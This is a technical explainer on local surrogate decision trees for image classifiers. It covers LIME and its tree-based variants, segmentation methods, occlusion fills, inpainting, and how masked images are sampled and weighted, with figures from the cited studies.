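# Local surrogate decision trees for image classifiers, and the limits of feature importance

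## What a local surrogate tree is and what question it answers

A local surrogate decision tree is a small model that imitates an image classifier on altered copies of a single photograph. The classifier is usually a neural network too large for anyone to read. The tree has a few branches and explains only one prediction.

In *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019) give the example of a photograph that Google's Inception network labels "African chameleon" with a probability of 0.9935. They cut the photograph into numbered regions, hid different combinations of them, recorded the network's answer each time and fitted a tree to the answers. Along one branch of that tree, where regions 28, 22 and 30 are all visible, the probability is 0.991. This is an average over altered copies that all showed those three regions but differed in which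 other regions they showed. So when the three regions are visible, the network is on average almost as confident as it is with the whole photograph, but 0.991 is not its answer to a picture of those regions alone.

### The parts of the explanation

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a probability for every class it has learned. For one photograph in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), Inception returned 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. Building a surrogate tree requires only the classifier's outputs, not the network's weights or architecture, which is why the literature calls the classifier a black box and the method model-agnostic.

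A segment is a connected region of the image, usually of similar colour, that the method treats as one unit. Many papers call this a "superpixel". A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each segment, where 1 means shown and 0 means hidden. A mask of all ones represents the original photograph. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) cut a photograph of an Eskimo dog into 11 segments, which gives 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, possible masks. Most classifiers cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so hiding a segment (occlusion) means replacing its pixels with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

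A surrogate is a simple model fitted to reproduce the classifier's outputs. Its input is the mask rather than the pixels. The neighbourhood is the set of masked images used to fit it, each with a weight. Images closer to the original usually get more weight.

The surrogate in this case is a regression tree, meaning a tree that predicts a number. Each split concerns one segment: masks that show the segment go one way, and masks that hide it go the other. A mask follows a path of such splits from the root until it reaches a leaf, where the splitting stops. The leaf holds one number, the weighted average of the classifier's probabilities over all the masked images that end up there:

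$$v = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the classifier's probability for masked image $i$ and $w_i$ is that image's weight.

In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) make the usual distinction between a local explanation, which concerns one specific input, and a global explanation, which concerns the classifier as a whole. The restriction to one input is especially tight for images. Segment 28 is a patch of one chameleon photograph and has no counterpart in the next photograph, so the tree cannot be reused there. Importance does not transfer either, because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature can matter a great deal across all inputs and very little for the one at hand, or the reverse.

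### The question and its boundaries

The question a local surrogate tree answers is this: how does this classifier's output change when someone hides parts of this one image?

That is narrower than asking how the network computes its answer. Fitting the tree uses only inputs and outputs, so two networks with entirely different internals would receive the same tree if they gave the same probabilities on the same masked images. The segment at the root of the tree is the one whose presence or absence best divides the recorded probabilities, but the network need not process that segment first, or process segments at all. The tree also only approximates the network's outputs. *LIMETREE* (2025), the journal version of Sokol and Flach's work, acknowledges that explanations of this type may not reflect the classifier's true behaviour and recommends always telling users how large the gap is. The closeness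 of the match is called fidelity, and State and colleagues require high fidelity before drawing any conclusion about a classifier from its surrogate.

The tree describes the classifier's behavior, not the object in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. An explanation that points to snow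 is correct about this classifier but is not evidence about wolves.

The method can vary only which segments are visible, so it cannot explain some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no list of shown and hidden segments can express the reason for the label.

### LIME, the linear version

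The procedure comes from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. The user first divides the image into segments. The program then makes altered copies of the image, each with a random set of segments greyed out. It sends every copy to the classifier, records the probability of one chosen class, and weights each result by how close the copy's mask is to the original image. Finally, it fits a linear model that gives every segment it keeps a single coefficient and predicts the probability by adding up the coefficients of the segments shown. Users read each coefficient as that segment's approximate contribution to the prediction (*Inpainting Insights*, 2026). The basic steps have barely changed since 2016. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on scanned pages, still describes segmentation, altered copies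 and a weighted local fit, and it lists both decision trees and linear models as possible surrogates.

### Why some researchers replaced the line with a tree

A linear surrogate is limited to adding the effects of individual segments. Suppose an image has two segments, A and B, and either is enough for the classifier to recognise the object. The classifier returns 0.9 if at least one is shown and 0.1 if both are hidden. With equal weights on the four masks, ordinary least squares gives a baseline of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.4 for each segment.

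| A | B | Classifier | Linear surrogate | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| shown | hidden | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| hidden | shown | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| shown | shown | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The linear model is wrong on every row, and more data would not fix it. A tree with two splits fits every row exactly. It splits on A, predicts 0.9 where A is shown, and splits on B only where A is hidden. When effects add, the linear model is simpler. If three segments independently contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a linear model needs three coefficients and a baseline, while an exact tree needs eight leaves.

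Overlap of this kind occurs in real photographs. In Sokol and Flach's example, Inception gives "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83% with nothing hidden, 77% with only segment 3 shown, and 81% with segments 3 and 7 shown. LIME's coefficients for segments 3 and 7 are about 0.4 and 0.3. The linear surrogate therefore adds about 30 percentage points for segment 7 in every mask, although showing it alongside segment 3 raises Inception's probability by only 4. A coefficient averages over many masks, so a single comparison cannot prove it wrong, but this one shows how far a segment's effect in a particular mask can be from its coefficient. The probabilities also depend on the fill colour. Sokol and Flach filled each hidden segment with its own average colour; when they used black instead, the probability with only segment 3 shown was just 9%.

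LIME's second limit is that it explains one class at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues fit a separate model for each class, with no constraint linking the models, so the predicted probabilities can add up to more than 1, which is impossible for real probabilities. Shi and colleagues report an example, although they do not remark on it. For a photograph containing a lamp and a couch, Inception gave a probability of 0.4785 to "table lamp" and 0.4203 to "studio couch". The two linear surrogates predicted 0.6264 and 0.6814, which add up to 1.31. The corresponding trees predicted 0.4309 and 0.4682.

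Switching to trees does not by itself remove this limit. Shi and colleagues also fit one tree per class, and two separate trees may split on different segments and give conflicting explanations. If the probability of class A is below one half, a surrogate for A alone also cannot show whether another class is more probable. Sokol and Flach propose a multi-output regression tree, in which each leaf holds an average probability for each of several classes. In the example from *LIMETREE*, a network labels a photograph of a dog and a ball "tennis ball" with 99.28% probability. One tree covers that class and two breeds of retriever, and it splits first on the segment containing the ball. When the ball is shown, "tennis ball" is the most probable class. When it is hidden, the two breeds are almost equally probable, and the segment with the dog's face determines which one ranks higher.

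Lastly, a linear surrogate can predict probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, as in the bottom row of the table. A tree's leaf value is always within that range because it is an average of probabilities. Sokol and Flach warn that the averages for several classes in one leaf might still add up to more than 1. This cannot happen with plain averaging, because if the class probabilities of every masked image sum to at most 1, so do their averages under the same weights. This is the weakest of the three arguments for trees, since a valid probability can still be far from what the classifier returns.

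### Where surrogate trees came from

The standard method for growing such trees, CART, predates this problem. Breiman, Friedman and colleagues set it out in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), whose initials gave it its name. They grew their trees directly from real-world data. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* introduces the approach with a hospital study that recorded 19 variables for each of 215 heart-attack patients. The tree has to sort the patients into two groups.

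In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* used a decision tree to approximate another model. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queries a neural network as a black box and learns a tree from its answers. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because each split divides the remaining examples, leaving very few for the lowest splits. TREPAN avoids this problem because the network can label as many new examples as the tree needs. On four problems with between 13 and 64 input features, TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases, using at most 15 splits.

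These were global surrogates, one tree for a whole network, and global use is still common. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) presents decision trees as the typical global surrogate and LIME as the local alternative. TREPAN relied on features that meant something to a reader, such as the entries in a heart patient's file, but a split on the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing. For images, LIME provided a short list of visible parts to use as features and a reason to stay close to one picture. Ribeiro and colleagues named decision trees as a permissible surrogate, with depth as the measure of complexity. They chose linear models for their own experiments, found that these worked well and left other families to later work.

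In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) used a local tree to answer a different question: why did the model give this output instead of that one? They trained a tree near the input to separate the class the user expected (the foil) from all others. Their explanation listed the conditions that differed between the leaf containing the input and the nearest leaf that predicted the foil. The explanations averaged only 1.33 conditions. They tested the method on flower measurements, diabetes and heart disease, but not on images.

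Shi and colleagues applied the local tree to image segments a year later and called the method Tree-LIME. They kept LIME's procedure but replaced the linear model with a CART regression tree, which they deepened until its error was small enough. They compared it numerically with linear LIME on only one handwritten digit and three classes in the photograph of the lamp and couch. Sokol and Flach released their multi-output version as a preprint in 2020. In the 2025 journal article, they tested it far more widely, on three image collections and two tabular datasets.

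## Dividing the image into segments and hiding them

Before fitting a tree, someone has to choose where the segments begin and end, since the tree can split only on segments, and what to paint over a segment when a mask hides it. In practice, people often leave both choices to the software. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, complain that researchers commonly reuse these settings from earlier work without asking whether they suit the problem. The settings can change which part of the image comes out as important, even for the same classifier and image.

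### How segmentation methods form regions

By default, LIME divides the image with quickshift. This method treats each pixel as a point in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position, and estimates the density of points around it. It then links each pixel to a nearby one where the density is higher. The links lead to local peaks in density, and all the pixels that reach the same peak form one segment. The user cannot set the number of segments directly, but can raise or lower it by changing the maximum length of a link and the size of the neighbourhood used to estimate density.

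SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) starts from a number, $k$. For an image of $N$ pixels it places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, then nudges each centre to the smoothest spot nearby so that it does not sit on an edge. Each pixel joins the centre with the smallest distance

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance across the image and $m$ sets the balance between them. A large $m$ gives compact, blocky segments, and a small one lets segments follow colour. SLIC moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats the assignment until the centres settle. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with $k = 20$, the centres start about 50 pixels apart.

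Comparisons often also include Felzenszwalb's method and compact watershed. Felzenszwalb's method merges neighbouring pixels into regions that are fairly uniform inside but differ a lot from the regions next to them. These regions tend to vary greatly in size. Compact watershed treats the image's edges as ridges in a landscape and floods the basins from chosen starting points.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tested all four on a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. They took 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, each with a single visible sign of infection, and compared LIME's top segment with an area marked by hand. They measured the match with the Jaccard coefficient, the overlap of two areas divided by their combined area. Default quickshift scored 0.52, Felzenszwalb 0.86,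 SLIC 0.96 and compact watershed 0.98. Tuning quickshift to the task raised its score to 0.89, a much larger gain than switching from tuned quickshift to any other method. They tuned the other methods for the same score, so all the high figures are optimistic. They expect compact watershed to do worse where the relevant areas are large and uneven.

All these methods group pixels by colour and position, with no notion of what an object is. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replace them with a foundation model, a large network trained on a very broad collection of images. Their method, DSEG-LIME, mainly uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines the things it finds in a picture. The outlines cannot serve as segments straight away, because they overlap and leave gaps. DSEG-LIME therefore works in several steps:

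1. It places a grid of 32 by 32 points over the image and asks SAM for an outline at each point.
2. It discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels.
3. It arranges the rest in a hierarchy. For outlines $s_1$ and $s_2$ it computes $|s_1 \cap s_2| / |s_2|$, the share of $s_2$ that lies inside $s_1$. If the share is high, $s_2$ becomes a part of $s_1$, as a door is part of a car.
4. It keeps the top level of the hierarchy and gives every unassigned pixel to the nearest segment.

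A user who wants more detail can then run a second round, in which DSEG-LIME adds the parts of the first round's highest-scoring segments.

Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME with the four older methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, adjusting each method to produce a similar number of segments. When they removed the segments LIME had selected, the classifier's answer changed for 72 images with DSEG-LIME, 39 with SLIC and 33 with quickshift. Part of that lead may arise because DSEG-LIME's explanations covered more of the image, and removing more of an image is more likely to change the answer. When they kept only the selected segments, DSEG-LIME had no such lead. The classifier's answer stayed the same for 77 images with DSEG-LIME, 74 with SLIC and 79 with watershed. Computing an explanation took an average of 28.5 seconds with DSEG-LIME, 16.1 with SLIC and 28.6 with quickshift.

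Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people, recruited online, to rate explanations of 20 of the images from 1 to 5. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16, and the next best method, Felzenszwalb, averaged 3.25. People evidently prefer explanations that highlight whole objects, but their preference is not evidence that the classifier works with whole objects. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect a model's logic. They add that DSEG-LIME may do worse than the older methods on images where seeing which features matter takes specialist knowledge.

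### What the number of segments costs

An image with $d$ segments has $2^d$ possible masks, which is 256 for eight segments, 2,048 for eleven and 1,048,576 for twenty. LIME typically sends about 1,000 masked images to the classifier for one explanation. That is enough to try every mask of an eight-segment image, and about twice as many would cover eleven segments. With twenty segments, 1,000 masks are less than 0.1% of the total, and the surrogate has to estimate the classifier's output for the rest. The DSEG-LIME comparison used 256 masks per photograph. The photographs had 21 segments on average, so this was roughly one in every 8,000 possible masks.

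Using a small number of segments makes the explanation coarser. Everything in a segment is shown or hidden together, so no surrogate can separate the effects of its parts. If one segment contains both a dog's muzzle and the collar beneath it, the tree cannot show which of them the classifier responds to.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026) measures both drawbacks on scanned pages. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 network on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, and explained its predictions on invoices, budgets and forms, three classes that it often confuses. They compared quickshift and SLIC with segments designed for documents, which were either boxes drawn around text by text-recognition software, rectangular grids, or combinations of the two. They kept the rest of the procedure constant, filling hidden segments with black, drawing every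 mask with equal probability and fitting a linear surrogate to between 100 and 8,000 masks.

The table gives some of their averages. Agreement is the rank correlation between the importance scores from repeated runs. Fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For insertion, the researchers started from a masked page and restored segments in order of importance, so a high score means the classifier's confidence returned quickly. For deletion, they hid segments in the same order, so a low score means confidence fell quickly.

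| Segmentation | Agreement | Fit | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and the rest of the page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
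| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The table only partly supports the researchers' explanation that their segments do better because they match the structure of a document more closely. The most repeatable explanations came from the 4 × 4 grid, which has 16 segments and ignores the content of the page. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes made agreement worse than SLIC's. The number of segments seems to matter at least as much for repeatability as their meaning does, and the researchers' plot supports this, because images with more segments converge more slowly. The boxes-only result also needs care, because the rest of the page belongs to no segment in that version and the surrogate can't assign it any importance. When the researchers added the rest of the page as a single segment, the insertion score dropped from 0.764 to 0.179.

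The text boxes clearly help in finding small features. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes that differ by class, and earlier research had shown that classifiers use them as a shortcut. In a sample of 60 pages, the text-box explanations ranked the code as the most important region on 15. SLIC's explanations placed the code among the top five segments on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it ranked 71st. SLIC probably merged the code with the blank paper around it or with other print. The researchers chose the 15 pages by the text-box result, so the comparison cannot reveal codes that SLIC found and the text boxes missed. It does show that an explanation can rank a shortcut low because no segment fits it.

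A surrogate tree must learn every split from a limited number of masked images, which favors using few segments, drawn around the things a user has reason to suspect. Sokol and Flach suggest letting a person draw the segments, which appears to give better results than edge-based segmentation but is hard to automate.

### Why the average colour hides so little

When a segment of an image is hidden, something has to fill the gap, whereas a word can be deleted from a text because most text classifiers accept a shorter text. By default, LIME fills the segment with its own average colour.

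A short calculation shows the weakness of that choice. Take one colour channel of a segment with pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, mean $\bar{x}$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and fill the segment with a single value $c$. The average squared change to a pixel is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - c)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\bar{x} - c)^2$$

Using the mean colour sets $c = \bar{x}$ and makes the second term zero, so the mean alters the segment less than any other solid colour. The remaining term is the variance, which is close to zero for clear sky, a blurred background or snow, so the fill barely changes these segments. The problem is worse for small segments, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike and a small patch is therefore nearly uniform.

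Filling each segment with its own average colour also preserves edges, because many segmentation methods place their borders along the outlines of objects. If a brown segment lies next to a white one, the outline between them is still visible after both are filled. The masked photograph can become a mosaic in which the object is still easy to recognise.

The Eskimo dog photograph from Sokol and Flach shows how much the fill colour can matter. The probability of "Eskimo dog" was 83% for the whole picture. With only segment 3 visible, it was 77% under mean colour but 9% under black. Anyone who saw only the mean-colour result would conclude that segment 3 is almost sufficient for the prediction. Under black, Inception's top prediction was "Siberian husky" at 59%, followed by "chihuahua" at 17%. The fall from 77% to 9% somewhat overstates the change, because much of the probability moved to a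 similar-looking sled dog, and the two breeds together still received 68%.

The fill colour also changed the importance scores. Sokol and Flach ran LIME twice with the same masks, changing only the colour. With a black fill, the top two segments swapped places. Segment 3's coefficient fell from 0.409 to 0.299, which put it behind segment 7 at 0.332.

These results led them to reconsider one of the best-known claims in the field, that LIME exposed a classifier which recognised the animal by the snow. In their photograph, filling each snowy segment with its average colour produces an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. Such a faint change may hardly affect the classifier's output, so they doubt that this is a sound way for LIME to measure the importance of snow.

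The doubt is justified but limited in scope. If the fill leaves the snow in place, a mean-colour explanation will tend to understate the snow's importance, so a low score does not show that the classifier ignores snow. Sokol and Flach were also explaining Inception, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had built a separate wolf detector and deliberately trained it on wolves in snow, so their case against it did not rest on LIME alone. Still, a mean-colour explanation cannot by itself settle whether a pale, even background matters.

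### Testing the colours against each other

One photograph could be an exception, so Sokol and Flach ran a larger experiment. They chose 100 photographs at random from ImageNet and used SLIC to divide each into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments. They hid segments in steps from none to all, with 20 random patterns at each step, and repeated this with eight fills for the hidden segments: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, the mean colour, and a random colour for each segment. For every masked image, they recorded how much Inception's probability changed for the top class it had predicted for the unmasked photograph, then averaged the squared changes.

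Hiding segments with mean colour changed the predicted probability less than any other fill did, and the gap widened as the segments became smaller. The six fixed colours had almost identical effects at every level of detail, and random colours were similar. The paper concludes that users should avoid mean colour.

Their results are good evidence that mean colour leaves more of the class visible, but weaker evidence for using solid colours. The experiment counts a bigger change in the output as better hiding, but the output can change because the dog has disappeared or because the network has never seen a dog surrounded by large black polygons. The close agreement among the six colours is also an average over 100 photographs. The colours may still differ considerably on a single image, which is all that a local explanation is about.

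Sokol and Flach point out that using a fixed colour assumes that no class is biased towards it. A classifier that mistakes a pale background for snow would presumably respond to a white fill as if it were snow. The fill can also be close to the colours it replaces. By the calculation above, black changes snow a great deal but hardly changes a night sky. A solid fill erases the edges between hidden segments, but it creates a sharp new edge wherever a hidden segment meets a visible one.

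Filling hidden segments with random colours avoids favouring any one class, but the same mask can then produce different images and different probabilities. Sokol and Flach recommend a deterministic fill, which is also necessary for a tree's leaf values to be exact.

### Blur, noise and generated content

Filling a segment with a mean colour or a solid colour produces a picture unlike anything a camera takes, and the classifier may behave differently on such pictures than on real ones. The same objection applies when researchers test explanations by deleting segments. Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, tried to stay closer to real photographs by blurring a segment, adding noise to it or changing its contrast, all of which happen to ordinary photographs.

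They tested the idea on 25 reference pictures and distorted copies of them, using a Vision Transformer as the classifier. They reasoned that a robust method should explain a photograph and a slightly noisy copy in nearly the same way. With LIME's usual weighting of masks, altering segments in the same way as the distortion (for example, blurring them when the copy was blurred) made the two explanations at least as similar as standard LIME did. They also tried weighting each masked image by how similar it looks to the original, using a measure modelled on human vision called MS-SSIM. This made the explanations more alike on average for every type of distortion and every way of altering segments. With this weighting, matching the alteration to the distortion no longer reliably helped.

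Blurring improves consistency, but the consistency measure favours weak alterations because it compares raw importance scores. A blur too slight to affect the classifier would give every segment a score near zero in both pictures. The two explanations would then agree almost perfectly without showing which segments matter. Using blur also assumes that the evidence for a class lies in fine detail. Blur leaves colour and rough shape in place, so it shares much of the weakness of filling a segment with its mean colour.

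Inpainting uses a generative network to replace a hidden segment with plausible content, such as more grass where a dog was standing. *Inpainting Insights*, published in July 2026, begins by testing eight simpler, fixed rules for choosing a fill on a photograph of the class "band-aid". The fills included black, the mean colour of the whole image, the mean colour of the neighbouring segments and the median colour at the image's border. The band-aid did not rank as the most important segment under any of these rules, although the classifier's gradients suggest that it influences the prediction. The researchers found that such rules fail when the fill resembles what it covers or when the segment's outline reveals the object.

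Their own method, LILI, keeps LIME's procedure but fills the hidden segments using an inpainting network called LaMa. On the band-aid photograph, LILI does rank the band-aid first. At first, LaMa could rebuild a hidden object from the thin rim that Quickshift tends to leave outside the segment. In one photograph of three rose hips, it painted the rose hips back in. The researchers solved this by expanding each hidden area by a few pixels, after which LaMa filled the space with background.

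On FID, a standard measure of the distance between real and altered images (lower is better), LILI scored 6.7, ordinary LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5. LIME-G is an earlier inpainting version by Agarwal and Nguyen that used an older network, DeepFill. It scored worse than ordinary LIME's flat patches of colour, so inpainting does not guarantee realism. A realistic image may also fail to hide anything, since a network that restored every rose hip perfectly would get an excellent FID score.

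The evidence that the explanations improved is weaker. The researchers cropped each image to the region an explanation marked as important, then scored it on how small the crop was and how confidently the network recognised it, with lower scores being better. On 100 images, LILI averaged −1.82 with an expansion of 3 pixels, compared with −1.63 for LIME. But the scores varied widely between images, with the middle half spanning more than a full point, and 3 pixels was the best of four settings tried on those same images. At 8 pixels, LILI scored −1.69, slightly worse than LIME-G at −1.74.

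LILI's explanations were also a little less repeatable than LIME's. Agreement between ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.85 for LILI, 0.89 for LIME and 0.72 for LIME-G. The researchers suspect that this is because the content painted into a segment depends on which other segments are hidden. This dependence helps when an object spans two segments, since LaMa can erase the object fully only if both are hidden. But it also makes a tree harder to read, because "segment 7 hidden" no longer refers to one fixed change. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI and 4.4 with LIME.

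Inpainting also changes the meaning of a split in the tree, which now compares the original segment with what the generator would put in its place. This comparison is often sensible when the segment is a whole object against a background. It makes less sense for half a face, because the most plausible filling completes the face. According to Sokol and Flach, methods of this kind mostly suit segments that contain one self-contained object, so inpainting suits SAM's outlines better than quickshift's fragments.

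### Checks to make before fitting a tree

No fill is neutral, and the simplest way to check how much the choice matters for a given photograph is to look at a few dozen of the masked images. If a person can still recognise the object or see snow in segments that are meant to be hidden, the classifier probably can too. With inpainting, the user can check whether the fill has recreated the hidden object.

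The user should also record the classifier's output for the fully hidden image. If the original photograph gets 0.83 for a class and the fully hidden one still gets 0.60, the fill either leaves most of the evidence in place or itself raises the score for that class, and low importance scores mean very little. With a solid colour, the fully hidden image is the same blank rectangle for every photograph of that size, so one query per colour shows which classes the colour favours. The check is less informative with inpainting, because the generator has no visible surroundings to work from.

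Finally, it is worth rebuilding the explanation with a second colour and then with a second segmentation. The second colour should be far from the first and from the main colours of the picture, and the user should reuse the same masks, as Sokol and Flach did, so that any difference comes from the fill. Segment numbers do not carry over between segmentations, so the user should instead check whether the regions at the roots of the two trees cover roughly the same pixels. If they do not, the user should show both trees and name the settings that produced each.

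## Sampling masked images and fitting the tree

After choosing the segments and the fill, the user chooses which masks to send to the classifier and how large the tree can grow. The choice of masks matters as much as the tree, because a tree fitted to photographs with half their segments hidden describes how the classifier treats those photographs, and the classifier may behave quite differently when only one segment is hidden.

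### Listing every mask or drawing at random

When an image has few segments, the user can query the classifier on every possible mask. Sokol and Flach do this in their image experiments with LIMEtree. Eight segments need 256 queries. Random sampling is less efficient here because masks repeat. On average, 1,000 random draws would still miss about five of the 256 masks. Using every mask also makes the data repeatable if the fill is deterministic and the classifier always returns the same output for the same image.

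As the number of segments grows, memory can run out before running time becomes a problem, because the program makes an altered copy of the image for each mask. One colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 0.8 megabytes if each value occupies four bytes, so the 2,048 copies for eleven segments take about 1.6 gigabytes. Sokol and Flach advise sending the copies to the classifier in batches. With twenty segments, using every possible mask is impractical, so most users draw a sample instead.

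Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that LIME, by default, shows each segment with probability one half, independently of the others. The default number of masks is 1,000. The calculations below use 50 segments and 1,000 masks, the settings used for LIME in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), which introduced LIME-G.

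### Why random masks are seldom local

Fifty coin tosses nearly always give something close to 25 heads. About 97% of the masks show between 18 and 32 segments. The probability of drawing a mask that hides exactly one segment is

$$\frac{50}{2^{50}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-14}$$

or about 4 in 100 trillion. Even a mask that hides ten segments or fewer turns up only about once in 84,000 draws. A user who draws 1,000 masks will therefore almost certainly see no picture that resembles the original closely, although the method promises a local explanation.

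LIME tries to restore locality with weights. It measures how far a mask is from the original by the cosine distance between the mask and a list of all ones. If the mask shows $k$ of $d$ segments, the cosine of the angle between the two lists is $k/(\sqrt{k}\sqrt{d}) = \sqrt{k/d}$, which gives

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}, \qquad w = \sqrt{\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\text{distance}}{0.25}\right)^2\right)}$$

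The kernel width, 0.25, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The formula uses only the number of shown segments, so hiding a large segment in the centre lowers a mask's weight by the same amount as hiding a sliver at the edge. For 50 segments, the values are as follows.

| Segments shown | Distance | Weight | Probability of drawing such a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 9 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
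| 49 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| 40 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.112 |
| 18 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.016 |

A half-hidden image still has a weight of about 0.50, so the original photograph would count only twice as much. A stricter weighting would not help much, because weights can only favour images that are in the sample. With a kernel width of 0.1, a mask showing 32 of the 50 segments would count about ten times as much as one showing 25, but it is still far from the whole picture. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a more general version of LIME, objects that an explanation is not local if its samples are far from the original image.

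The square root is worth checking when comparing implementations, because published versions of the formula differ. Garreau and Mardaoui use an equivalent form that divides the squared distance by $2 \times 0.25^2$. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) omits both the root and the factor of 2, which would reduce the weight of a half-hidden image to 0.25.

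Rashid and colleagues' main concern is that the classifier's outputs may barely vary across the masked images. If a classifier can no longer recognise the object when half the picture is missing, it returns almost the same low probability for all 1,000 masks, leaving little for a surrogate to explain. They demonstrate this with a photograph that a ResNet-50 labels "hyena" with 99.46% probability. As they increased the number of segments from 50 to 200, the range of outputs narrowed and LIME's coefficients became small and nearly equal. Outputs can also cluster at high probabilities. In a photograph of an indigo bunting, filling segments with their mean colour left most outputs high, whereas filling them with black spread the outputs across the whole range.

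They measure the problem by dividing the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the outputs by the probability for the unaltered photograph. A user can compute this before fitting a tree, without running the classifier again. If the result is close to zero, the tree will be splitting on very small differences, so the user should first change the masks, the fill or the number of segments.

### Other ways to draw the masks

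Rashid and colleagues' own solution is a coin whose bias changes from one mask to the next. For each mask, the program picks a number $q$ between 0 and 1 at random, then shows each segment with probability $q$. All counts of shown segments, from none to all 50, become equally likely, so a mask that hides exactly one segment turns up about once in every 51 draws. To keep the fit comparable with ordinary LIME, they then multiply the weight of a mask with $k$ shown segments by

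$$\frac{(d+1)\binom{d}{k}}{2^d}$$

They tried this on 150 ImageNet photographs, each cut into about 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments, with ten runs per setting. The outputs covered more of the possible range, and the coefficients picked out particular regions in photographs where ordinary LIME had given nearly uniform scores.

However, the correction cancels most of the gain in locality. With 50 segments, the correction is about 5.7 for a half-hidden mask and about 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> for a mask that hides one segment. The nearly complete images are now in the sample, but they have practically no influence on the fit. Because so many masks receive tiny weights, a sample of 1,000 carries roughly as much information as 250 ordinary masks. Some of the extra contrast between coefficients could therefore be noise, especially with 200 coefficients to estimate. Rashid and colleagues mention a version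 that gives every count of shown segments equal weight, but they did not test it. A user can fit a tree this way by drawing $q$ for each mask and leaving out the correction. The tree then describes a neighbourhood with as many nearly complete images as half-hidden ones, and the user should state this alongside the result.

*GLIME* instead recommends drawing samples from a distribution already concentrated near the original. For masks, this could mean showing each segment with probability 0.9. A mask of 50 segments would then hide five on average, and about 3% of masks would hide exactly one. But specific combinations of hidden segments become rare, which is a drawback for a tree. Out of 1,000 masks, about 100 hide any given segment, about 10 hide a given pair and about one hides a given set of three. If the classifier needs only one of two segments, hiding just one changes nothing, and the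 tree has only about ten images from which to learn that hiding both matters. Sampling close to the photograph is therefore good for measuring the effect of removing one piece, but it gives the tree few examples of the combinations that are the main reason for using a tree.

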